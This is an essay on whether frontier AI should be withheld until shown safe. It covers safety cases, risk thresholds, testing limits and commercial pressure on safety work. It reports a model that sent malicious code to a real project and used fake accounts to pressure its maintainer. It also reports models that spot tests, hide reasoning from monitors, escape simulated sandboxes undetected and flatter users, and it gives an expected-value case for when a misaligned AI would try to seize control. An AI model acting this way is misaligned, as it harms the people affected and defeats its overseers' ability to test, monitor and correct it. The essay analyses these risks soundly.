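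They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on expected harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A law against selling AGI without proof of safety would do the first two. The order that took Fable 5 off the market arguably did all three, although it came after someone demonstrated a way around the model's filters. It was issued three weeks after they published the essay. They object much less to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

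The journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted the essay, agreed with them about jobs but not about danger. By their account, he thinks AI is abnormal because it develops abilities that even its makers do not expect, which may justify stopping companies from selling it. Resilience partly addresses this concern, since a well-defended hospital is safer against attacks nobody predicted. But defenders need some idea of what to defend, and they might get no warning of an unexpected ability.

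Resilience also protects people only after somebody has built it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has done little, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. LawAI, a research institute, argues that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee transformative AI, so they must start before such AI exists. The practical work can also be slow. Project Glasswing's partners soon found flaws faster than they could repair them. If a company can release a model in weeks but a hospital needs a year to secure its computers, withholding the model for a few months gives the hospital some of the time it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that restricted access may help in the short run.

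The conflict over open models is deeper. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and published weights because these prevent a few companies from controlling AI and let many people use it for defence. They acknowledge that the same policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course if AI does not develop as they expect, but a government could not recall weights that companies had already published.

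### Permissionless innovation

The policy analyst Adam Thierer argues more generally in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless somebody makes a compelling case that they will seriously harm society. He thinks governments can deal with other problems as they arise. He opposes the precautionary principle, under which innovators must show that a new product is safe before they may use it. His best example is the commercial internet, which American companies developed in the 1990s without asking a regulator to approve each new service.

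Thierer's strongest point is that nobody can prove a technology will cause no harm. A regulator who demands such proof can block anything, and large companies can afford the process better than small ones. But his rule has an exception for serious harm, so it does not settle the dispute over AGI. Amodei, Pachocki and many of their colleagues say the danger is serious, even though they have a commercial reason to say the opposite. Dealing with problems later also works only if people are still able to fix them by then.

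The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a moral case against slowing AI down. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he argues that doing so will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. His firm invests in AI companies, but he may still be right about AI's medical benefits. If an early release killed people, though, by the same reasoning the release would be wrong. His argument is persuasive only if the risk from releasing AI is small compared with the benefits.

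Andreessen dismisses the idea that AI will decide to kill people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment may be impossible in practice. Strong evidence that AGI was near and hard to control would give all three a reason to reconsider. Some supporters of release, including Altman, already accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that its misuse could. More evidence of those dangers would not necessarily change their minds, because they also doubt that withholding AI would make people safer.

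### What aircraft and medicines had to prove

In 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought AI was still so far from human intelligence that nobody could say what a safe design would look like. He compared calls to work out how to control superhuman AI with a demand in 1925, before anyone had invented the turbojet, to make long-distance passenger jets safe. Engineers later made jet engines extremely reliable through decades of design, testing and use.

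This is a good argument against demanding a complete theory of AGI safety before anyone knows how to build an AGI, but a much weaker one for selling a finished AGI untested. Airlines carried passengers for more than a decade before the United States passed its first federal aviation law in 1926, but jet airliners had to pass official tests before they entered service. Today, the maker of a large jet engine has to break off a fan blade at full speed and show that the casing can contain it.

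Even so, testing did not find every flaw. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952 with official approval. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its internal pressure until it failed, which showed that metal fatigue was the cause. LeCun is right that engineers learned from use, but they could do so because the harm from each accident was limited and airlines could ground the remaining aircraft. An AGI that copied itself to other computers would be much harder to shut down.

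Medicines have stricter rules. In 1937, an American company sold a drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing its safety, which was then legal. More than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Thierer could point out that Congress made this rule after the harm occurred, as he recommends, but the rule applied to all new drugs, including those that had not harmed anyone.

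In medicine, proof means strong evidence about a particular use. In a trial of 3,000 patients, a side effect that strikes one person in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of appearing at least once, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approving them. An AGI would be harder to test because it has no single use. Regulators could instead approve particular uses, such as diagnosing patients or controlling a power grid, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want. These approvals would not cover an AI that acted outside its approved use.

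Ordinary rules do not always let companies sell first, because many dangerous products need approval before they reach the public. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of successful regulation includes a licensing requirement. They credit the threat of losing a licence with helping to keep self-driving cars safe, and say that Cruise fell behind its more careful rival Waymo largely because it lost its licence.

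### Changes of view in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor became somewhat more cautious about AI's abilities in 2026 without abandoning their argument. In May, a post in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, but accepted the "mounting evidence" that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

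In his July keynote, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He took that possibility seriously but said it would not suddenly put everyone out of work. New medicines, for instance, often need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however clever their designers are. He also agreed that AGI had arrived in one sense, because existing models could eventually transform the economy even if they never improved. On this view, there is no particular moment when a ban on selling AGI should begin.

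Narayanan also said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great moments of human scientific creativity, when someone connects ideas that had seemed unrelated. Four months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz notes that a week before the proof, forecasters had expected one around 2035 (*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge wrote that he had guided Claude to the right approach, which joined two quite different ideas, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

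In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), Marcus called the result amazing but argued that it did not mean AGI had arrived, since Claude had needed months of expert guidance. The mathematician Olle Häggström took the opposite side in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026). He accused a colleague of moving the goalposts by still denying that AI was creative, on the grounds that no AI had thought of a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis.

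The proof is strong evidence against what Narayanan said about creativity. It is weaker evidence against his claim that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results people can check. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that computers checked all 175,187 files of the proof without finding an error. No computer can check a hospital's reorganisation that way. But Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that people can also test whether AI is getting better at building AI. Improvement at that task could produce the discontinuity for which Narayanan made an exception.

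Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have revised their framework since the attack on Hugging Face or the proof. In August, they published an essay, which they describe as "early evidence from two case studies", arguing that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Their 2025 essay says that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, not development. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with that claim, because it happened during a test inside OpenAI.

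## Can safety be shown before release, and to what standard?

Supporters of prompt deployment doubt that anyone can show such a general system is safe before people use it, while supporters of a moratorium want developers to do that. They disagree partly because showing that a system is safe could mean several things. A developer could offer a mathematical proof, an engineering argument or an estimate that the risk is below some limit. Scientists could agree that the system is safe, or the public could vote to accept it.

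### Mathematical proof

Engineers sometimes prove that software does what its specification requires. In 2009, Australian researchers did this for seL4, the core of an operating system, and used a computer to check the proof. seL4 had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but the proof had about 200,000. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, explains what a similar guarantee for AI would need: a mathematical model of the world the AI acts on, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a way to check that the AI will avoid them.

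Formal verification had been impractical for people to do on a large scale, but in 2025 OpenAI suggested that future AI might help with it. Rubinstein reported that computers had checked every file of Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which suggests that large-scale verification is becoming practical.

The other two requirements are harder to meet. Nobody has defined "harm" precisely enough to prove theorems about it, or built a model of the world that can predict how a persuasive answer will affect its reader. A proof also depends on its assumptions. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as described, so it cannot rule out an attack on a faulty chip. Proof is therefore a realistic standard for some of the software that confines a model or protects its weights, but not for an AGI that gives advice to the public.

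### How a safety case works

A safety case is a developer's argument, short of proof, that a system is safe enough. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and that developers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date until they retire the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says the method spread because accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question whether following design rules, which several industries had relied on, made developers think about the safety of the whole system.

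Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a model that anyone with a free online account could use. It has four parts:

- The scope describes the model, its users and its safeguards.
- The objective is that the model must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.
- The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tries. A developer might divide this into smaller claims, such as that the model cannot guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.
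- The evidence includes test results, reports from outside testers and expert opinion on which abilities would be dangerous.

The case also allows for a year of expected improvements in the software around the model and for some additional training. Once the model improves more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

A reviewer can challenge each step separately, for example by arguing that the testers didn't try hard enough or that the developer forgot about cyberattacks. The weakest step is the one from evidence to objective. If a model fails every test of its ability to make a virus, that is good evidence that it can't, but nobody knows how to turn that evidence into a probability of one in ten million.

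The sketch also relies on the model being weak. Developers could no longer make that argument for the strongest models of 2026. OpenAI had rated Astra at its highest danger level for cybersecurity, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A developer of such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to show this reliably.

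Anthropic has tried to show that its models are safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely" and that, if it exists, the company's precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. After that summer's incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

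Anthropic deserves credit for changing its conclusion in response to bad news. But phrases like "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" can be consistent with a great deal of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that "very unlikely" means 1% a year, that "somewhat likely" means 60%, and that a model with this kind of misalignment would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. The remaining risk would be 0.4% a year, 40,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

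Reviewers also depend on the company for access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR with only the report itself to go on. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic had never before left the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, out of testing a model before release. AISI did test the next version, Mythos 5.2. A safety case is worth much less if the developer can decide whether reviewers see the model, a power that nuclear operators do not have over reactor inspections.

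### How much risk other industries accept

Some regulators set explicit limits on acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the aviation and nuclear limits below. The last two rows are proposals that no regulator has adopted.

| Where the limit comes from | What it limits | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
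| UK nuclear power, "unacceptable" | Death of a member of the public | Above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year |
| UK nuclear power, "broadly acceptable" | Death of a member of the public | Below 1 in a million per plant per year |
| Buhl and colleagues' sketch | An AI causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people | Below 1 in 10 million per year |
| Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist | Human extinction from continued AI development | Below 2% in total |

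Aaronson calls his 2% figure a "Faust parameter", meaning the chance of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Spread over 20 years, it is about one in 1,000 a year for each person alive. That is ten times the risk British nuclear regulators call unacceptable, and everyone would die together. Aaronson argues that other things also threaten to wipe people out and that AI might save them. Nobody expects a power station to do that, so a higher limit for AGI is not absurd. But it needs good evidence that AGI would reduce those other risks.

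Testing alone could not show that an aircraft meets its limit of less than one failure in a billion hours. To be 95% confident of that, engineers would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, which would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years. They avoid this problem by combining independent systems. If two such systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

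OpenAI uses similar reasoning when it combines several safeguards so that all of them would have to fail before anything went wrong. If three safeguards each miss one attack in 100, and their failures are independent, only one attack in a million gets past all three. But if the same attacks get past all three, one in 100 succeeds. AI safeguards are likely to share weaknesses, since developers typically use one frontier AI to monitor another, as AISI explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Copies of a model also have the same faults, so their failures are not independent.

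Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for releasing a model. They recommend choosing an acceptable level of risk, working out which abilities would push a model above it, and testing for those abilities. Without these steps, a company's own limits may have little to do with what the public would accept. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limits.

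Testing before release works only if the developer says beforehand which result would be too high. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the exercise's submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. However, they rated none of the reports above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's higher danger level for biology. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but wanted to know what number would have changed the decision.

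Developers also increasingly judge a model by its "marginal risk", meaning how much risk it adds to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that they use different baselines. A company that compares each model to the ones already on sale can let total risk rise gradually. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 10%, none looks much worse than the last, but the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high.

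### Häggström on tolerable risk and consent

The Statement on Superintelligence asks for broad scientific agreement and strong public support, but scientists are far from agreeing. Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in 2024. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Agreement would be good evidence of safety if it came after independent scientists had examined the systems, but most people who know the strongest models well work for the companies that built them.

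Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that companies have no right to take this risk on everyone's behalf. He imagines a taxi driver who asks you and your family for permission to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so you would refuse. Häggström compares this with Altman's then-pending decision on whether to release GPT-5. The benefits and the possible loss are both much larger for an AI release, and nobody knows the probability of that loss. Unlike the taxi driver, AI companies do not ask permission from the people they put at risk.

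Häggström accepts that no activity is free of risk. He would not object to a one in 10³⁰ chance of extinction, but a one in a million chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. He does not treat that calculation as decisive, because philosophers disagree about how to weigh tiny chances of enormous losses. He gives no limit of his own, saying only that it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. Amodei, the head of an AI company, put the danger at 10% to 25% in 2023, well above Aaronson's limit.

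Häggström's best point is that risks add up. If a 2% risk were acceptable for one release, it would presumably be acceptable for the next, and for other companies' releases too. After 35 releases at 2% each, the chance that people had survived them all would be less than half. To keep the total under 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%. Anthropic alone released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. This arithmetic is too simple, because the risks of similar models may overlap, but anyone who sets a limit still has to say whether it covers one model, one company or all of them.

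Häggström also considers whether companies need people's consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but if every person on Earth could veto a technology, nobody could introduce one that affected everybody. He therefore rejects individual consent as a standard and asks for democratic consent, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it.

The 2023 essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* extends the argument to AGI that works as its developers intend, claiming that it would still impose their values on people who never agreed to them. The essay compares this to drugging a short-sighted stranger and surgically correcting their eyesight. The stranger would have reason to complain even if the surgery went well. One reader replied that the same argument would condemn industrialisation, which greatly improved people's lives without anybody voting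 for it.

That reply answers the complaint about values well, but it is weaker against the complaint about risk, because the builders of the first factories did not believe they had a 10% chance of killing everyone. Consent also has limits, since a vote that settles how much risk people will accept does not make a system safer, and voters in the United States cannot consent for people in India.

### Who has to prove it

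Häggström wants developers to show before deployment that the risk is small, and safety cases also put the burden of proof on developers. Thierer puts it on whoever wants to restrict a technology. This choice matters especially when the evidence is poor, because whoever has the burden of proof then loses. A safety standard that no developer can meet amounts to a ban, but if critics have to prove danger, companies can release almost anything until something goes wrong.

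One practical reason to make developers prove safety is that they have the model, the training records and the money to run tests, while critics often can't examine a system until it is on sale. But a regulator who requires this proof also has to choose a standard that a safe system could meet.

### What users found that testers had missed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people, endorsing their doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

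The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it released the update anyway. Users soon complained. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see there was a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

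This supports gradual release, because within days hundreds of millions of users revealed a fault that the tests had missed, and OpenAI could undo the change. But testers had noticed something was wrong, and OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, which researchers had been studying for years. The small trial with users was also misleading, because people liked being flattered. One likely cause of the fault was that OpenAI had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so data from real use probably helped create the fault as well as reveal it.

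Misuse can be just as hard to predict. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI said it had prepared for people to use GPT-3 for political disinformation, but then found people using it to write spam for dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies. Laboratory tests of the model's abilities would not have shown how popular these uses would be, because that depends on what people want.

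The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It calls this problem an "evaluation gap". The report also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

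Tests before release can miss rare dangerous behavior that would happen often at commercial scale. If a model passes 10,000 tests without doing anything dangerous, testers can be 95% confident that it acts dangerously in fewer than about three of every 10,000 uses. At a billion uses a day, that still allows up to about 300,000 dangerous acts a day. More tests without a failure would lower this limit, but only for the kinds of situation the testers thought to include.

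### When testing is dangerous

Häggström makes a more basic objection to testing. A test shows that a model is safe only if the model is not both able and inclined to deceive the testers, which is one of the things they are trying to find out. His conclusion that current testing is, strictly speaking, useless goes too far, because a deceptive model would have to recognise every important test and never slip up. He also worries that testers have to use a model before they know whether it is safe, and that worry turned out to be justified.

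In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its practice at the time, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI says nobody came to harm, and it has since tightened its security.

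AISI then repeated the exercise in simulation to find out why the model had done this (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people who were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

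A model's belief that it is being tested can therefore make it behave worse. If developers dismissed every bad result because the model thought the people weren't real, they would miss the cases in which the model is mistaken. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

### When a model suspects a test

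Testers worry more about the opposite effect, in which a model behaves well because it recognises a test. According to 凤凰网's summary of findings that AISI published in December 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when it told them they were being monitored.

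The 96% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour in 96% of runs, or even that it always concluded that it was in a test. Anthropic comes closer to measuring changes in behaviour when an investigator looks inside the model for signs of what it is representing, and a second AI judges whether awareness of a test influenced a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

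Suppose testers think a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive, and that an honest model passes a test 99% of the time. If a deceptive model doesn't recognise the test and passes only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of deception to about 2%. If a deceptive model recognises the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.6%. Repeating the test would not help much, because a model that recognised it once would probably do so again.

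AISI and Anthropic have already interpreted one set of test results differently. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in their tests, but one attributed newer models' better behaviour to better training and the other to awareness of being tested. Good behaviour in the tests is consistent with both explanations, so it can't show which is right.

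To separate the two, researchers can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use, or they can interfere with the model directly. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed some of the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Such experiments measure the effect that cheema wants to know about, but researchers can suppress only the signs they have learned to recognise.

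### Why good behaviour in use may not last

Releasing a model does not solve this problem. A model that suspects it is being tested in almost every run may well suspect the same during ordinary work, and behave well there for the same reason. That would protect people while the model remained unsure, but not if it found a way to check whether it was being tested. An AGI with internet access might have many ways to do that.

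Karnofsky's King Lear problem, in which an AI behaves well only while people control it, can arise here too. Suppose a misaligned AI would gain 10 units of whatever it wants by seizing control, and lose 1 if people caught it trying. With a 1% chance of success, an attempt has an expected gain of 0.1 and an expected loss of 0.99, so the AI does better by cooperating. Once the chance of success passes about 9%, it does better by making the attempt. Its good behavior until then would be real, but all of it would come from situations in which an attempt wasn't worth the risk.

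By then the failure might be too large to learn from. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o in a day, but a developer might have no way to recall an AGI that had copied itself elsewhere.

This argument assumes that an AI has stable aims and can plan patiently around them. Most of the misconduct that companies reported in 2026 was much clumsier. During an exercise, Mythos 5 pressed a stranger to accept malicious code, whereas an AI waiting for a better opportunity would have avoided attention. This is some evidence that it wasn't practicing patient deception, but a model that hid its aims successfully would not appear in a list of incidents.

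Monitoring a model in use could catch an attempt that tests missed. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats monitoring as one of three kinds of oversight, along with audits before deployment and investigations after incidents. But evidence from monitoring is getting weaker too. AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

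Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. It was also running without its normal safeguards, and the monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. But a refusal might mean either that the model respected the rules or that it suspected a test, and AISI, like everyone else, has difficulty telling which.

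Reading a model's written reasoning helps only if the model needs to write it down. Without showing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematical problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that make AI easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

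### What each kind of evidence can settle

Laboratory tests are usually better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model designs a working cyberattack in a test, it has the ability to do so. If it doesn't, it may lack the ability, it may have held back, or the testers may not have known how to bring the ability out. Tests can therefore give good grounds for stopping a release. They can also show whether particular safeguards withstand determined attempts to get around them, as AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 did.

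Use gives better evidence about faults that are common, visible and reversible, such as sycophancy, the spam and the racist role-play. It is also the only way to learn how a product affects people's jobs and relationships, since those effects depend on how many people adopt it and what they use it for.

Evidence from use about rare, catastrophic misuse would come only after a catastrophe, so the best evidence available comes from testing dangerous abilities and the safeguards around them. These tests can show that a safeguard resists every attack the testers know. That may be enough for a temporary release to vetted users, but it can't show that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below one in ten million.

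Catastrophic misalignment is the hardest risk to assess. A model that behaves well in tests and in use may be aligned, or it may never have had a good enough opportunity to misbehave. Examining the model's internals could help distinguish these cases, but no existing method does so reliably. At present, the most convincing argument a developer can make is that a model is too weak or too well confined to cause a catastrophe. An AGI would not be weak, and selling it to the public would loosen its confinement.

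## Has commercial pressure weakened safety work?

Outsiders can check little of the evidence that a frontier model is safe, so they depend on companies to do safety work that takes time and money. The race models predict that companies close to a large prize will do less of this work. The evidence on whether they have done less concerns the conduct of a few companies since 2019, and much of it comes from people who have left those companies.

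### OpenAI becomes a company

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and left the non-profit's board in control. The board used that control in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days under a mostly new board. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan the following May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

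In October 2025, OpenAI finished converting its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares, the right to appoint the company's directors, and a safety committee that can halt releases. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' returns.

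Investors pressed OpenAI to restructure. The Japanese company SoftBank could have halved a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI had not done so by the end of 2025. The new structure's effect on safety work is less clear. Fried, a scholar whose views appear in Fortune (2026), thinks the directors who dismissed Altman "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because he stayed while they and many safety-minded researchers left. But the board never gave safety as its reason, and Adam D'Angelo, a director who voted against Altman, kept his seat. Many of the employees who revolted were about to sell shares at a high price, but many also thought the board had explained its decision badly.

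### The 20% pledge and Leike's resignation

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI far smarter than people. Sutskever and Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By the time of the report, Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had moved the rest of the team into other groups.

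OpenAI's pledge of computing power is documented, but the allegation that it fell short comes from anonymous sources. Leike's public resignation statement supports them. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month, which gave him some reason to criticise a competitor. But Altman did not dispute his account, and agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

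The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered 20% of OpenAI's 2023 computing power while the company kept buying chips. If its supply doubled every year, the pledged amount would be only 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. OpenAI did not explain how it would spread the computing power over the four years, so outsiders cannot tell exactly when it fell behind.

Chips were scarce in 2023, and managers may have doubted that the team could make good use of more of them. But OpenAI was short of chips partly because so many people were using ChatGPT. If the anonymous accounts are accurate, this is the clearest known case of a product taking resources from safety research.

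### Days instead of months

In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI planned to give some testers of o3, a new reasoning model, less than a week.

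In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. OpenAI had presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. The company said that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

OpenAI replied to the Financial Times that automated tests had made its work faster. That is plausible for tests with fixed questions and answers, but less convincing for testing in which people look for abilities nobody thought to ask about, as GPT-4's testers did. When o3 came out, METR wrote that it had examined the model in a relatively short time with simple tools, which supports part of the newspaper's account on the record.

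Days of access are an imperfect measure of how thorough a test is. METR had Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before its release and ran only a few tests of its own (METR, 2026). But Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called the group's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 "a big step forward", partly because OpenAI had answered a checklist on whether the test results could be misleading. Outside testers may therefore have had less time than in 2023 but better information, though most of it came from the companies they were checking.

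### When a rival releases something dangerous

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in the same month as the Financial Times report. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

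A reasonable argument for the clause is that if criminals can already get a dangerous ability from one company, they lose little when another withholds it. But the clause lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. It also makes a safety requirement less useful as a signal to rivals, because they can no longer count on OpenAI to hold back if they don't.

A clause OpenAI published shows that competition can affect its safety requirements, whatever the company is competing for. Anthropic had added a similar provision to its own policy six months earlier. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any adjustment under the clause so far.

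### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set precautions for each level of danger its models might pose. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models become dangerous faster than it can add the precautions. The essay stresses "implicitly" and argues that Anthropic never actually promised to pause. That reading is too lenient, because the policy also stated explicitly that following it would commit Anthropic to pausing. Some staff also treated it as a promise. The essay cites a longtime critic who recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had his crew bind him.

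Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay, describes the new "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" as goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) is more favourable and highlights the new risk reports.

| | Policy of September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
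|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic delays only if it believes it is ahead of its rivals and the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| Future safeguards | Requirements tied to each level of danger | Published goals, which Anthropic grades itself |
| Reports on overall risk | None required | Every three to six months, with room for outside review |

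Anthropic gives competition as a reason for changing its policy. Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead, and the company stated in the new policy that some future safeguards might be impossible unless the whole industry acted together.

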